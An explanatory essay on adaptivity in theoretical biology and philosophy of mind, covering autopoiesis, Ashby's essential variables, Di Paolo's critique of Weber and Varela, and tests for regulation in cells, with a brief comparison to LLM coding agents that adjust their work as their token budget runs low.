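# Adaptivity and the regulation of viability boundaries in living and artificial systems

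## Self-production, viability and sense-making

Adaptivity, in theoretical biology and the philosophy of mind, is a system's capacity to register whether it is heading towards its own breakdown and to change course if it is. The standard example is a bacterium short of sugar, which samples the liquid around it and swims to where the sugar is more concentrated. A coding agent, a language model set up to write and run software, can seem to do something similar. If it is told that it has few tokens left (tokens are the word fragments that make up a model's text), it may skip an optional test, save its work and write a closing summary. Both change what they do as a supply runs down, but it is less clear that they are doing the same kind of thing. The bacterium dies if it goes without sugar for long enough, but it is hard to say what would end when the agent runs out of tokens.

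Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, introduced the term "adaptivity" in this sense and argued that a living thing's ability to produce itself is not enough to give it a point of view on the world. His argument builds on an older theory of self-production and an even older view of survival as staying within limits.

### Self-production

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that all living things make themselves. They called this autopoiesis, from the Greek words for self and making. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes the components that keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than factories. In *Autopoiesis*, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) illustrated the definition with a computer simulation of a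 minimal case.

The living cell is the usual illustration, and Di Paolo and Thompson trace the loop inside it in *The Enactive Approach*. The membrane holds the cell's catalysts close together. Without it they would drift apart, and the metabolic reactions they speed up would run at a very different rate or not at all. The membrane in turn needs repair, and the same reactions produce the materials for it.

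Di Paolo and Thompson also give a procedure for finding such loops. An investigator interferes with one process and watches the others. Turning up a thermostat changes a room's temperature, but unplugging the air conditioner stops temperature regulation, and only an effect as drastic as this shows that one process enables another. The investigator draws an arrow for every enabling relation. A set of processes forms a closed network if each member has an arrow coming in from another member and an arrow going out to another member. Sunlight enables a plant's photosynthesis, but no arrow runs back from the plant to the sun, so the sun is outside the network. The investigator chooses what to measure, and someone who ignored a cell's membrane would probably miss the loop, but the choice does not create the loop. The procedure therefore appeals to people who want to say what a system is without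 relying on convention.

Maturana separated a system's organization from its structure. The organization is the set of relations among processes that must hold for the system to remain that system. The structure is the actual components and relations among them at a given time. A cell takes in molecules, breaks others down and grows, so its structure changes constantly while its organization stays the same. If the loop between membrane and metabolism breaks, the organization is lost, even if every molecule is still present.

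No cell does this in isolation. It takes in sugar from the liquid around it and releases waste, and the resulting changes in the liquid affect the cell in turn. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) write this relation as a pair of equations, dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E), where S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. How fast each one changes depends on the current state of both. The two equations have the same form, so neither the cell nor the liquid has a special role. This mutual influence is called structural coupling as long as the system's organization survives it. A detergent that dissolves the membrane also influences the cell, but it ends the coupling because it destroys that organization.

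A system is precarious if its existence depends on its own continued activity, without which it would decay. For Di Paolo and Thompson, a process in a network is precarious if it would stop without the support of the rest of the network. A process that outside help would keep going is not precarious. This condition is narrower than ordinary wear, which affects everything material. They add it because closed networks are easy to produce. In a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that a computer updates by fixed rules, neighbouring squares can hold one another in an unchanging state. Their dependencies form a closed loop, but the squares have no tendency to run down. In a living cell, each process tends to run down and the others hold off the decline, so the cell has to keep working and drawing in matter and energy to maintain itself.

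### Survival as staying inside a region

Two decades earlier, in *Design for a Brain*, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1952) had located the difference between a live animal and a dead one in what he called essential variables, quantities that must stay within limits for the animal to go on living. He observed that matter and energy cannot account for the difference, because both survive the animal's death. A fall in a man's systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 soon kills him, while cutting his hair from four inches to one is trivial. Ashby thought that an experimenter could identify the essential variables without knowing any physiology, by starting animals off from many different states. A large change in an inessential variable fades away, while a large change in an essential one sets off deviations that keep growing until the animal has turned into something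 quite different. He conceded that the line between essential and inessential is blurred, and asked only for a rough order of importance.

An animal's need for food and water can be shown on a graph, with its food reserve on the horizontal axis and its water reserve on the vertical axis. The animal dies if either reserve falls below a minimum or rises above a maximum, so the states in which it can live form a rectangle. This rectangle is the viability region, and its edge is the viability boundary. The animal's state at any moment is a point, which traces a path over the animal's life. The point moves down and to the left when the animal rests, because both reserves drain. Eating moves it right, and drinking moves it up. If food starts 6 units above its minimum and falls by 1 an hour, while water starts 4 units above its minimum and falls by 2 an hour, an animal that neither eats nor drinks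 reaches the boundary in two hours. Its water is then at the minimum, although its food is still 4 units above.

If the nearest pond is three hours away, this animal is already doomed, although both its variables are still within limits. McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, therefore distinguish dying from death. Dying is a part of life that takes time and happens inside the region, while death is the moment the path leaves it. No distance to the pond is lethal in itself, so the distance does not alter the region's shape, but it does determine whether the animal survives.

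Plenty of one resource does not make up for a lack of another. *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* (McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer, 2025) gives the example of a yeast cell that has glucose but none of the other nutrients it needs for growth. The cell quickly produces harmful oxygen compounds and dies. The rectangle simplifies the real situation in one respect, because it treats food and water as running down independently. Ashby's essential variables are closely linked. If a rat's pulse drops to zero, its breathing soon stops, its temperature falls to that of the room and bacteria multiply in its tissues.

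Artificial versions usually keep the simplification. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) describes a simulated agent that moves over a map of resources and has several internal stocks, with names like "glucostat" and "osmostat". Each stock drains at a constant rate, so an agent that settles on a rich patch of one resource lets the others run down. This is the food-and-water problem again, except that the designers gave every stock a set-point, and an agent that misses a set-point does not thereby cease to exist.

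Ashby then defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits, and applied this definition very widely. Low water in the blood, for example, reduces sweating and causes thirst. A thirsty fish need only swallow, while an antelope on the veldt has to search, travel and find a way down to the river, but Ashby saw no difference of principle between the two. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, a set of lecture slides, identified a problem with this account. Some of Ashby's own mechanisms start to work only when an essential variable has gone out of bounds. This raises the question of how an essential variable can go out of bounds without killing the animal and, if it can, what makes it essential. Di Paolo attributed the problem to treating adaptation and viability as the same thing.

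Ashby's figures for blood glucose suggest a way round this problem. Below about 0.06 per cent the tissues starve, but the adrenal glands already respond at about 0.07 per cent by releasing adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. The gap between the two levels gives the body time to act. From a theory that includes only the lower limit, we can tell whether the animal stayed inside the region, but not whether anything in the animal registered that the limit was getting close. Ashby pointed out that a pendulum always returns to the centre, but we can explain this without supposing that the pendulum registers its deviation.

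He also thought the boundary between an organism and its environment could be drawn wherever was convenient. When a mechanic with an artificial arm repairs an engine, for example, the arm can be counted as part of the mechanic or as part of the machinery. Di Paolo and Thompson reject this for living bodies. They argue that a living body sets its own boundary by producing what lies inside it.

### Sense-making

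Their view belongs to the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that treats cognition as something a living body does. Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch founded it with *The Embodied Mind* in 1991. Its central term is sense-making, which means that a system treats what it encounters as good, bad or indifferent for itself. Sugar, for example, is food only for an organism whose metabolism can use it, and a bacterium with such a metabolism treats it as food by swimming towards it. Calling this sense-making does not by itself imply that the bacterium feels anything.

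Some experiments support a link between swimming and metabolism. Whether a bacterium is hungry or full often affects how it follows chemicals, although Di Paolo and Thompson report that researchers assumed for decades that it did not. Some species ignore a chemical they cannot digest, even though it excites the same sensors as a nutrient. If an experimenter blocks the metabolism of one attractant, the cells stop swimming towards it but still swim towards the others. Another usable food in the liquid can stop them from pursuing any of the attractants tested. These cells respond to what a chemical does for them, and not just to whether it fits a sensor. The evidence covers particular species, however, and a bacterium that chases anything that fits its sensor would be relying on a signal that usually, but not always, accompanies nourishment.

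Enactivists tie sense-making to life because living things can fail by a standard of their own. Barandiaran and Egbert (2014), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, remark that one can describe a bacterium as failing to climb a sugar gradient, but that it makes little sense to describe a planet as failing to follow its orbit. Failure requires a standard, and a clock has one only because somebody wants to know the time. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a cell's standard comes from its own organization, which determines what the cell, being precarious, must do to continue existing.

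The argument is weakest where Barandiaran and colleagues move, with little hesitation, from saying that a system must do something to avoid falling apart to saying that it ought to do it. A reader who rejects this step can still accept the weaker claim that a cell's organization, not an observer's interest, determines which changes will destroy it. Most of what follows depends only on this weaker claim.

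Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an agent must regulate its own interactions with its environment, and must do so according to a norm. A kitten warmed by its mother gets what its body needs, but the mother does the regulating. A person with a Parkinson's tremor produces the movement, but the movement serves no norm. A bacterium that swims toward food because its metabolism is short of it meets both conditions. They also leave room for agency based on self-sustaining networks of neural activity or habits, rather than metabolism. Di Paolo and Thompson are more guarded about machines. A computer model of a precarious system need not be precarious itself, just as a simulated river is not a river. They suspect that real precariousness may require a material system whose parts depend on one another for their existence, and computers do not typically work like that.

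### AI agents and the order of the checks

Engineers now use "AI agent" to mean a language model run in a loop. The model reads some text, calls a tool such as a file editor or a web search, reads the result and continues until it finishes or something stops it. The model alone only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the loop, supplies the tools and manages the text that the model sees. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, and this limit, counted in tokens, is its context window. A long job fills the window with code, error messages and the agent's own earlier remarks, and the harness must then cut or condense something or the run stops. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which Barandiaran and colleagues quote, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and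 acting on it through effectors. Coding agents easily meet this definition, as do thermostats.

The shared word therefore does not show that the two cases are alike, and the comparison with the bacterium has to go step by step. The first step is to decide what the system is. For the bacterium, the obvious candidate is the membrane and the metabolism inside it. For the coding agent, the candidates include the model, a single run, and the run together with its harness, which do not all end at the same time. The second step is to find the system's limits, which means identifying the variables that must stay in range and the point at which leaving that range ends the system rather than only spoiling its work. Monitoring and regulation come third, because a change in behaviour can hardly count as steering away from a limit until someone has shown that the limit exists. The last step is to ask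 where the limits come from, because a system may track a limit reliably whether it follows from the system's own organization or from a number set by a designer.

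## Why self-production alone gives a system no point of view

If every self-producing system monitored its own course, an investigator who found a closed, precarious network would know, without a separate test for monitoring, that the network treats some encounters as good for it and others as bad. Weber and Varela reached essentially this conclusion in *Life after Kant* (2002), and Di Paolo's 2005 paper was largely a reply to them.

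### Weber and Varela's argument

Weber and Varela wrote about teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes, and wanted to show that some purposes belong to the organism itself. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant observed that the parts of an organism produce and sustain one another, so that the organism is "both cause and effect of itself". He called such a thing a natural purpose. But he also thought that human beings cannot help judging organisms this way, and that this does not settle how organisms really are. Many biologists since then have treated talk of purposes as a convenience. They say that a bird migrates to find food, as long as they can replace the purpose with a causal account that ends in natural selection.

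Weber and Varela drew on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who started from metabolism. A living cell keeps replacing its molecules and dies if it stops, so Jonas regarded its existence as its own achievement. Weber and Varela thought he lacked only a scientific theory of how matter could do this, and that autopoiesis supplied one.

Weber and Varela's argument has three steps. First, they claim that self-production sets a norm, by which a system's processes succeed if the system continues and fail if it does not. In their words, self-production "is already and inevitably a self-affirmation". Second, they claim that the system evaluates what it encounters by this norm. An outside stimulus matters to the system only through its effect on self-production, and so attracts or repels it. Physically neutral surroundings thus become a world in which things matter. Third, since both claims are supposed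 to hold for anything that produces itself, they conclude that self-production is enough for sense-making, and that even the simplest cell has a point of view.

Some theorists admit that a biochemist can describe the loop between membrane and metabolism entirely from the outside, but maintain that the same loop also establishes a point of view without any further mechanism.

The main example used to argue that self-production gives a system a point of view comes from a paper by Varela. Sucrose becomes food for a bacterium because the bacterium swims towards the sugar and uses it to keep going. Using sucrose is part of the bacterium's self-production, but swimming towards it is a separate ability, since a cell that stayed where it was would produce itself just as well for as long as the sugar lasted. If the example is convincing because of the swimming, it supports only the weaker conclusion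 that a self-producing system has a point of view if it can also steer.

### Di Paolo's reasons for rejecting the second step

Di Paolo accepts that self-production gives a system a norm that no observer has imposed on it, but he denies that the system therefore evaluates anything by that norm. A norm can apply to a system that has no way of using it. Strong radiation, for example, is bad for a human body by the body's own standard, but we have no sense organ for it, so someone can walk into a contaminated room without noticing.

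One of his reasons is that autopoiesis has no degrees. A system either has the self-producing organization or lacks it. We can write this norm as n(x) = 1 if the organization holds in state x, and n(x) = 0 otherwise. If x and y are both living states, then n(x) = n(y), so the norm ranks neither above the other. The thirsty animal from the previous section had two hours of water left and was three hours from the nearest pond. It scores 1, and so does an animal drinking from the pond.

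A modeller could produce a finer ranking by dividing each of the animal's reserves by the rate at which it is lost. If the animal has six hours of food and two hours of water, it has two hours left. If it found a puddle and drank an hour's worth of water, it would have three. This ranking has degrees, and it depends on facts about the animal rather than on the modeller's interests. But to get it, the modeller had to add rates of loss and a forecast to the bare fact that the organization holds. The calculation also does nothing for the animal unless something inside the animal varies with the time left.

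Di Paolo's next reason is that when a system conserves its organization, it does not follow that the system did anything to keep it. A self-producing system conserves its organization by definition for as long as it exists, since without that organization it would no longer be the same system. A cell might survive the next hour because it counteracted a threat or because no threat came along, and it fits the definition equally well in both cases.

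Even self-repair need not involve any monitoring. In the simulation by Varela, Maturana and Uribe, a catalyst makes links that join into a chain around it. Links in the chain sometimes decay, and a loose link that happens to be nearby can then fill the gap. The catalyst works the same way whether the chain is whole or broken. The chain therefore has some robustness, meaning that it survives a range of disturbances, although nothing in the system registers that a link is missing.

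Thompson, in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, describes a similar case from chemistry. Researchers have made vesicles, tiny bubbles enclosed by a membrane, that produce their own boundary and can repair it when it ruptures. They have no metabolism and cannot adjust how they interact with their surroundings as a bacterium can. If these vesicles are autopoietic, they are counterexamples to Weber and Varela, because they produce themselves without making sense of anything. A defender could reply that they are not autopoietic, because Weber and Varela's definition requires a network of reactions that regenerates itself, and the vesicles produce little more than their own membrane. The strength of this counterexample therefore depends on how strictly we read the definition. Di Paolo's other examples avoid this difficulty because they involve systems that everybody agrees are alive.

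Someone who falls from a cliff, for instance, is alive until the impact. Until then, the person's organization and structural coupling with the surroundings both hold, so nothing has gone wrong by the norm of autopoiesis. After the impact, the person is dead and can no longer use the norm. The norm is therefore all or nothing, and only an observer, who can predict that the fall will be fatal, can use it to judge the fall while it is happening. Real people who fall from cliffs are terrified, but their terror depends on an ability to register what is coming, which self-production alone does not include.

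Di Paolo also uses the example of the bacterium and the sugar to argue against Weber and Varela. Suppose that a bacterium can maintain its organization at either of two sugar concentrations. Autopoiesis alone then gives it no reason to swim from the lower to the higher. Yet bacteria do swim up such gradients, and Thompson explains how. A bacterium swims forward when its flagella rotate in a coordinated way and tumbles at random when they do not. It keeps its direction while the level of a nutrient is rising and tumbles when the level falls, until it happens on a direction in which the level rises again. To do this, the cell has to compare the present level with the level a moment earlier, and the definition of autopoiesis does not require it to make comparisons.

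The higher concentration is often better for the bacterium because it leaves more in reserve. But a reserve is only worth having if things might get worse, so its value depends on how the bacterium's situation is likely to develop, which we can't determine from whether its organization holds now.

Finally, the theory has no place for stress, illness or fatigue. A sick animal is alive, so its organization holds just as a healthy animal's does. But it has typically lost some of its capacity to cope with further trouble, so a cold night that a healthy animal would survive might kill it. Ashby's example of blood glucose illustrates the same gap. Much that matters to the animal happens between the glucose level at which its body responds and the lower level at which its tissues starve, but the theory treats that whole range alike because its only criterion is whether the organization still holds.

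Di Paolo's remedy is to require adaptivity in addition to self-production. Weber and Varela report that Jonas distrusted cybernetics because he thought talk of regulation would not go far enough, and Di Paolo's position can accommodate this worry. A thermostat regulates temperature, but its existence does not depend on the result. On Di Paolo's view, regulation amounts to sense-making only in a system whose existence depends on it.

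### Whether autopoiesis already included regulation

Weber and Varela's defenders could reply that Di Paolo's notion of autopoiesis is weaker than the original. Maturana and Varela first described an autopoietic machine as a homeostatic machine that holds its own organization constant. Homeostasis usually involves active correction, as when a cold mammal shivers. If autopoiesis is homeostatic in this sense, every autopoietic system counteracts threats to its organization, and the second step of the argument might hold.

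Di Paolo partly grants this. The original theory can be read this way, and on that reading it included adaptivity from the start. But the reading requires more than the definition provides. A mammal's temperature can drop by a degree and recover, but its organization is either present or lost, and once it is lost, no system remains to restore it. An active system must therefore regulate something else that can vary while the organization holds, such as a reserve of sugar, and respond to changes in it before they become fatal. Reading autopoiesis as active homeostasis already assumes these further variables and a way of responding to them, which Di Paolo wanted to make explicit.

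Later authors still differ over how to describe the change. *From autopoiesis to self-optimization* (2023) treats precariousness, adaptivity and agency as concepts that bring out a complexity hidden in the original idea. Di Paolo and Thompson call such developments extensions of the original framework, and perhaps even departures from it. The difference does not matter in practice, because an investigator who finds a self-producing network has to test whether it regulates itself on either reading. The broad reading only requires that the network pass this test before it is called autopoietic, while the narrow reading does not. The disagreement is about the history of the word and does not affect Di Paolo's argument.

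Thompson, who had worked closely with Varela, has changed how he uses the term "autopoiesis". He says he used it in *Mind in Life* (2007) in a broad sense that included adaptivity. In *Living Ways of Sense Making* he separates the two and accepts the amendment that autopoiesis is necessary but not sufficient, and that adaptivity is also required. *Laying down a forking path*, which he later wrote with Di Paolo and Randall Beer, treats adaptivity as an established part of the enactive approach.

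Maturana and Varela held that anything autopoietic is alive. Thompson disagrees, because he thinks self-production alone is not enough for something to be recognizably living. This claim goes further than Di Paolo's argument requires. The examples of the cliff and the sugar show only that self-production does not by itself involve evaluation. Someone who accepts that could still regard a self-repairing vesicle as a very simple living thing with no point of view.

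Thompson also borrows a contrast from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty that helps explain what the amendment adds. A soap bubble settles into balance with the pressures actually acting on it, whereas an organism seeks balance with conditions that are so far only virtual. The swimming bacterium does this when it changes direction because the sugar level is falling, even though there may still be enough around it.

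### The case for doing without purposes

Orthodox autopoietic theorists, who follow Maturana, would not repair Weber and Varela's argument. They think biology can describe living things the way physics describes rivers and lightning, without referring to purposes or values. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, defend this approach against enactivism, although they do not claim to have shown that it is true. They mainly criticize *Mind in Life*, where Thompson argued that a living system has a perspective because it is autonomous, meaning that it determines its own activity and that its processes form a closed loop.

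The first reply is that determining one's own activity is not special to living systems. When someone presses a button on a tape recorder, the press starts the tape, but the machine's structure determines what happens next. Maturana thought that in every physical system, an outside event can trigger a change, but the system's own structure determines what the change will be. If he was right, self-determination in this sense cannot explain why a bacterium has a point of view and a tape recorder has none.

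Villalobos and Ward argue that a closed loop of sensing and movement also gives a system no point of view. What an animal senses depends on how it moves, and how it moves depends on what it senses, so an observer can start the description with either. They compare an arrow, which has a beginning, an end and a direction, with a circle, which has none of these. The environment is one part of the circle, and nothing about the circle makes the rest of it directed at that part. Observers naturally see the animal as directed towards its environment because they are in that environment themselves. Maturana even concluded that a living system, understood as a loop of this kind, cannot tell inside from outside.

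This last conclusion goes too far if it applies to the whole organism. The circle that Villalobos and Ward discuss is the loop of sensing and moving, but a cell also makes its own membrane, so the boundary between it and the sugar outside does not depend on where an observer draws it. Villalobos and Ward could accept this and still point out that a boundary does not make the cell directed at anything. An enactivist would have to explain why a system with such a boundary is directed at something beyond it.

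Enactivists answer that an organism interacts with only some parts of its environment, depending on what its body needs. Villalobos and Ward compare this with a candle. A flame depends on oxygen but not on argon, and it goes out if the oxygen is used up. It also changes the air around it, and the air affects how it burns. Nobody thinks the flame values or seeks oxygen. Villalobos and Ward concede that closure and selective interaction might together be enough for a perspective even if neither is enough alone, but they ask enactivists to explain why the combination would be enough.

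The candle example is a good objection to Weber and Varela, who infer directly that a system values whatever it depends on. But Di Paolo objects to the same inference, and Villalobos and Ward explicitly leave adaptivity out of their discussion. Their article therefore leaves open whether a self-producing system that also monitors and regulates its course differs from a flame. If anything, it strengthens Di Paolo's case that self-production alone is not enough.

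An orthodox theorist could extend the objection to adaptivity itself. The bacterium compares sugar levels through a chemical process, and a complete description of that process need not mention good or bad. This objection would not undermine Di Paolo's criticism of Weber and Varela, but it would challenge his own claim that adaptivity turns self-production into sense-making. The theorist could agree with him about which systems monitor their course towards breakdown and still regard "point of view" as only a name for that ability.

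In *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science*, Villalobos and Ward raise a different objection, to enactivists' use of Jonas, who started from our experience of having purposes and inferred that other organisms have them too. They regard this inference as anthropomorphic and argue that enactivists should either give it up or describe a kind of scientific enquiry that can tolerate it. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, a published reply, argues that enactivists do try to give their claims about purposes a rigorous scientific justification. Weber and Varela are vulnerable to the objection because they say that we recognize purpose in a bacterium swimming away from a repellent partly because we know it in ourselves. Di Paolo's amendment is less vulnerable because experimenters can find out whether a cell registers a falling sugar level without assuming anything about what hunger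 feels like, although they would still have to decide whether to call the result a point of view.

### Values beyond survival

Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, doubts that survival is a sufficient basis for enactivist norms, even with adaptivity added. He objects that these norms are purely proscriptive, meaning that they rule things out but recommend nothing. A speed limit is proscriptive in this sense because it forbids driving too fast but does not set a destination. Similarly, enactive norms count against states that threaten a system's viability but do not distinguish among the rest.

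Varela, Thompson and Rosch accepted this consequence in *The Embodied Mind*, where they rejected the idea that organisms are fitted to some optimum. Weber and Varela seem to want more, since they quote Jonas's remark that if permanence were all that mattered, life should never have started. Later enactivists have written about play and about organisms that enrich their identities, and Barrett thinks these are hard to explain without positive values. But he also thinks positive values are hard to reconcile with autonomy, presumably because a standard that goes beyond keeping the present system in existence would have to come from outside it.

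Barrett does not think Di Paolo has solved this problem. On his reading, an adaptive system aims only to restore an identity that leaves some details open, never to become a new version of itself. The restored system may happen to be better off than before. Barrett calls this "proscriptive normativity plus fortuitous change". If someone takes up walking to recover from an illness and discovers a love of mountains, adaptivity might explain the recovery, but the love of mountains would count as a lucky side effect.

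Part of this criticism is too strong. Under autopoiesis alone, living states do not differ in value, which was Di Paolo's own complaint. Adaptivity does introduce a difference, because a living system can be heading toward the boundary or away from it. But adaptivity does not rank two courses that are equally safe.

In the sugar example, if the bacterium would do equally well at both concentrations whatever happened next, adaptivity gives it no more reason to swim to the higher one than autopoiesis did. Swimming there is adaptive only if staying put would bring the cell closer to running out of sugar, perhaps because it is using up the sugar around it. Thompson writes that for bacteria more sucrose is better than less. This may well be true in their usual conditions, but the need to survive is not enough to establish it.

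Barrett's objection therefore limits what the amended theory can explain, but it does not rescue the inference from self-production to sense-making. The theory can still explain how a system steers away from breakdown, though it may not explain creativity or enjoyment. Enactivists have tried to widen it by allowing one organism to contain several self-maintaining individuals, and Barrett agrees that this enriches the theory considerably. A pianist, for example, might maintain a habit of playing as well as a body. But the habit's only norm would again be that it should continue, which does not explain why the pianist enjoys the music.

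## What adaptivity requires and how to check for it

Di Paolo claims that a system needs adaptivity as well as self-production to have a point of view. This claim is useful only if we can tell which systems are adaptive. He defined adaptivity as a system's capacity, in some circumstances, to tell whether it is approaching its viability boundary or moving away from it, and to act on the difference. The system does this when it has come close enough to the boundary, and its action slows or reverses the approach so that it does not reach the boundary while still heading outwards. An experimenter can test each part of this definition separately, and a system may pass one test and fail another.

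### The definition clause by clause

Barandiaran and Egbert imagine a cell that bursts above 57°C because its reactions then run so fast that waste cannot get out in time. Suppose this cell can swim and an experimenter controls the temperature of the water around it.

The words "in some circumstances" mean that the capacity need not work everywhere. A cell that escapes from hot water in a wide dish might die in a narrow tube, but this would not show that it lacks the capacity. Any particular failure is therefore easy to explain away, so the experimenter should specify in advance the conditions in which the cell ought to escape. A cell that fails in all of them does not meet the definition.

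Next, the cell must respond once it is close enough to the boundary. It can ignore a rise from 20°C to 25°C and still be adaptive. To check this, the experimenter can warm the water slowly and note the temperature at which the cell's swimming changes. The cell passes if it still has time to get away, and fails if its swimming changes only when it is about to burst.

The experimenter can test whether the cell distinguishes tendencies by bringing the water to 52°C twice, once by warming it and once by cooling it, so that the temperature is the same but the tendency is opposite. If something inside the cell, such as the activity of a signalling molecule, reliably differs between the two cases, the cell distinguishes them. If nothing differs, the cell registers at most the temperature. That might be enough in a hot spring where water at 52°C always keeps getting hotter, because temperature would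 then be a good proxy for the tendency. But in cooling water, the same cell would flee even though the danger had already passed.

The cell must also act on the distinction. To test this, an experimenter can block the path from the signal to the flagella. If cells in warming and cooling water swam differently before the block but alike after it, the difference depended on the signal. If they still swim differently, the heat may be affecting the flagella directly.

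The last clause concerns the result. The cell's margin is 57 degrees minus its temperature, and it must not reach zero while it is still shrinking. Slowing the approach counts as progress under the definition, but a cell that only slows its warming will still burst later, so its margin must eventually stop shrinking. The experimenter can put intact cells and cells whose response is blocked in the same warming water. If the intact cells survive and the blocked ones burst, the response saved them. If both survive, the water was not dangerous enough to test the response, and if both burst, the response was too weak or too late.

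The blocked cell also shows why monitoring alone is not enough. It still registers that the water is warming but swims into the hot water anyway. Response without monitoring is not enough either. A cell that reversed direction every ten seconds, whatever the temperature, would sometimes leave hot water in time, but it would leave cool water just as readily.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) argues that any system that regulates itself well must have a model of its environment. This does not rule out response without monitoring, because the paper's notion of regulation covers thermostats as well as organisms, and the model it describes follows from the system's dynamics, without anyone having to find a part of the system that does the modelling. Even if the theorem applies to the heat-sensitive cell, the experimenter still has to find out whether the cell distinguishes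 warming from cooling.

### Robustness and the chemoton

A system can survive many disturbances without monitoring any of them, as the self-repairing chain in the 1974 computer model of autopoiesis does. Robustness concerns how much a system can survive, whereas adaptivity concerns how it survives. The two can come apart in either direction. Some bacterial spores survive boiling because of the way they are built, while a swimming bacterium that steers well may die in the same water. (Forming the spore in the first place can be a response to starvation, so the same organism may be adaptive at one stage and merely robust at another.)

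A harder case is the chemoton, a hypothetical minimal cell designed by the theoretical biologist Tibor Gánti. It consists of three self-reproducing chemical loops: a metabolic cycle, a loop that copies a template molecule, and a loop that builds the membrane. Each loop uses what the others supply, so a change in one alters the rates of the others, and in simulations the whole system can compensate for changes in nutrient supply. But template copying starts only above a certain threshold. Both Gánti and Di Paolo saw this threshold as the beginnings of regulation, because it allows one loop to lose synchrony with the others.

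Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015) disagree in *Biological regulation*. They argue that the threshold only delays one loop relative to the others. All three loops still produce the chemoton's response to a shortage together, so we cannot say that one part regulates another. They accept that other chemotons, with looser connections between the loops, could contain a regulator.

A simulation could settle part of this dispute by running the chemoton through a series of shortages, first with the threshold and then with copying that slows gradually as supplies fall. If both versions broke down under the same shortages, the threshold would not affect survival. If only the version with the threshold survived, and it survived because copying stopped as the system neared breakdown, Di Paolo would have a good case for calling it adaptive. Bich and colleagues could still refuse to call it regulation,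 because they require a particular kind of mechanism and not just a particular result.

### Regulation as a second level of control

Bich and colleagues start from the network of reactions that produces and maintains the cell's components. This network has some stability of its own. If a disturbance changes the amount of one substance, the change spreads through the reactions that use it, and the whole network may settle down again. In feedback inhibition, for example, a product of a chain of reactions binds to an enzyme that drives an early step in the chain and switches the enzyme off, so production slows as the product builds up.

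Bich and colleagues decide that this borderline case is not regulation, although many biologists would call it that. Their reason is that the controlling enzyme is also part of the production line, and its activity depends directly on how much the line produces. They reserve "regulation" for control by a separate subsystem that acts on the network from a second level. The cell must make this subsystem, but the subsystem's activity must not depend on how much of it the cell makes. A specific change in conditions switches the subsystem on, and it then shifts the cell into a different way of working that copes with the change.

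The steering mechanism of a swimming bacterium meets these conditions. It depends on a protein called CheY, which can bind either to the cell's chemical receptors or to the motors that turn its flagella. When a change outside the cell activates a receptor, CheY gains a phosphate group, detaches from the receptor and binds to a motor. The motor reverses and the cell tumbles. The protein's form carries the signal, so the amount of protein need not change.

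Another example is the lac operon, a set of bacterial genes for three enzymes used in digesting lactose. A repressor protein binds to the DNA and blocks these genes, but releases it when lactose is present. A second protein helps turn the genes on, but only when glucose is scarce. The cell therefore makes the enzymes only if it has lactose and lacks glucose, which is the more efficient fuel. A cell contains only about four copies of the repressor, and that number stays steady while the genes switch on and off.

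Bich and colleagues think a separate regulator matters because a network without one has to correct itself through many local interactions. The larger the network, the longer this can take, and the harder it is to reach the right response to a particular disturbance. A dedicated switch is faster and does not slow down as the cell becomes more complex.

Bich and colleagues' account is stricter than Di Paolo's in one way, since feedback inhibition might keep a cell away from its viability boundary and so meet his criterion but not theirs. It is more lenient in another, since the lac operon responds to which sugars are present, and they do not require the cell to be anywhere near starvation. Similarly, on the classical account of bacterial steering, metabolism builds and powers the signalling pathway but does not affect the signal, so the pathway would work the same way in a well-fed cell as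 in a hungry one. A separate regulator is therefore good evidence that a cell monitors something, but the experimenter still has to show that what it monitors tracks the approach to breakdown.

### Behaviour as the regulation of coupling

Regulation can be internal, as when a cell switches enzymes, or it can change how the system interacts with its surroundings. Enactivists reserve the word "behaviour" for the second kind. Everything interacts with its surroundings, so interaction alone is not behaviour. Barandiaran and colleagues compare someone who dives from a cliff with someone who falls off it. Only the diver has done something, even though gravity and air resistance affect both bodies in nearly the same way apart from a split second at the edge.

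To capture the difference, they add a third equation, Δp = H_T(S), to the two that describe how the system and its environment affect each other. Here p is one of the conditions on the coupling, such as the body's contact with solid ground, and the agent's state S changes p during an interval T. The diver's leg muscles ended that contact at the edge, and from then on the diver's motion was mostly due to gravity. The environment can also change such conditions by accident, but an agent does so systematically and repeatedly.

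On this account, an agent does not have to supply the energy for its actions. A gliding bird is acting even though the wind carries it and it moves its wings only slightly. A cell that takes in water by passive osmosis may benefit, but it is not behaving, because nothing in its organization brings the exchange about. A change in p must also serve a norm of the system to count as regulation, so a tremor does not qualify.

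An observer who filmed only the diver's fall would find almost nothing to distinguish the two cases, and would probably miss the moment that matters even with good statistics on the movement. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore think that claims about agency are much stronger if they rest on how the system works inside as well as on what it does.

### Degrees, recursion and phases

Unlike autopoiesis, adaptivity comes in degrees. One cell might escape from water that warms by 1°C a minute but not by 4°C a minute, while another escapes from both. Some cells might cope only with heat, and others with both heat and hunger. A useful test report therefore states which threats the system can handle and at what speeds.

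Adaptivity can also be recursive, with a system regulating its approach to a state that would trigger a more basic defence. A dog pants when it overheats, and it loses water by panting. If it moves into the shade before it needs to pant, it avoids triggering this defence. The temperature at which panting starts then acts as an inner limit, which the dog can cross and recross without dying. This may solve Di Paolo's puzzle about Ashby's essential variables. If one of them goes out of bounds and the animal survives, the bound was probably an inner limit.

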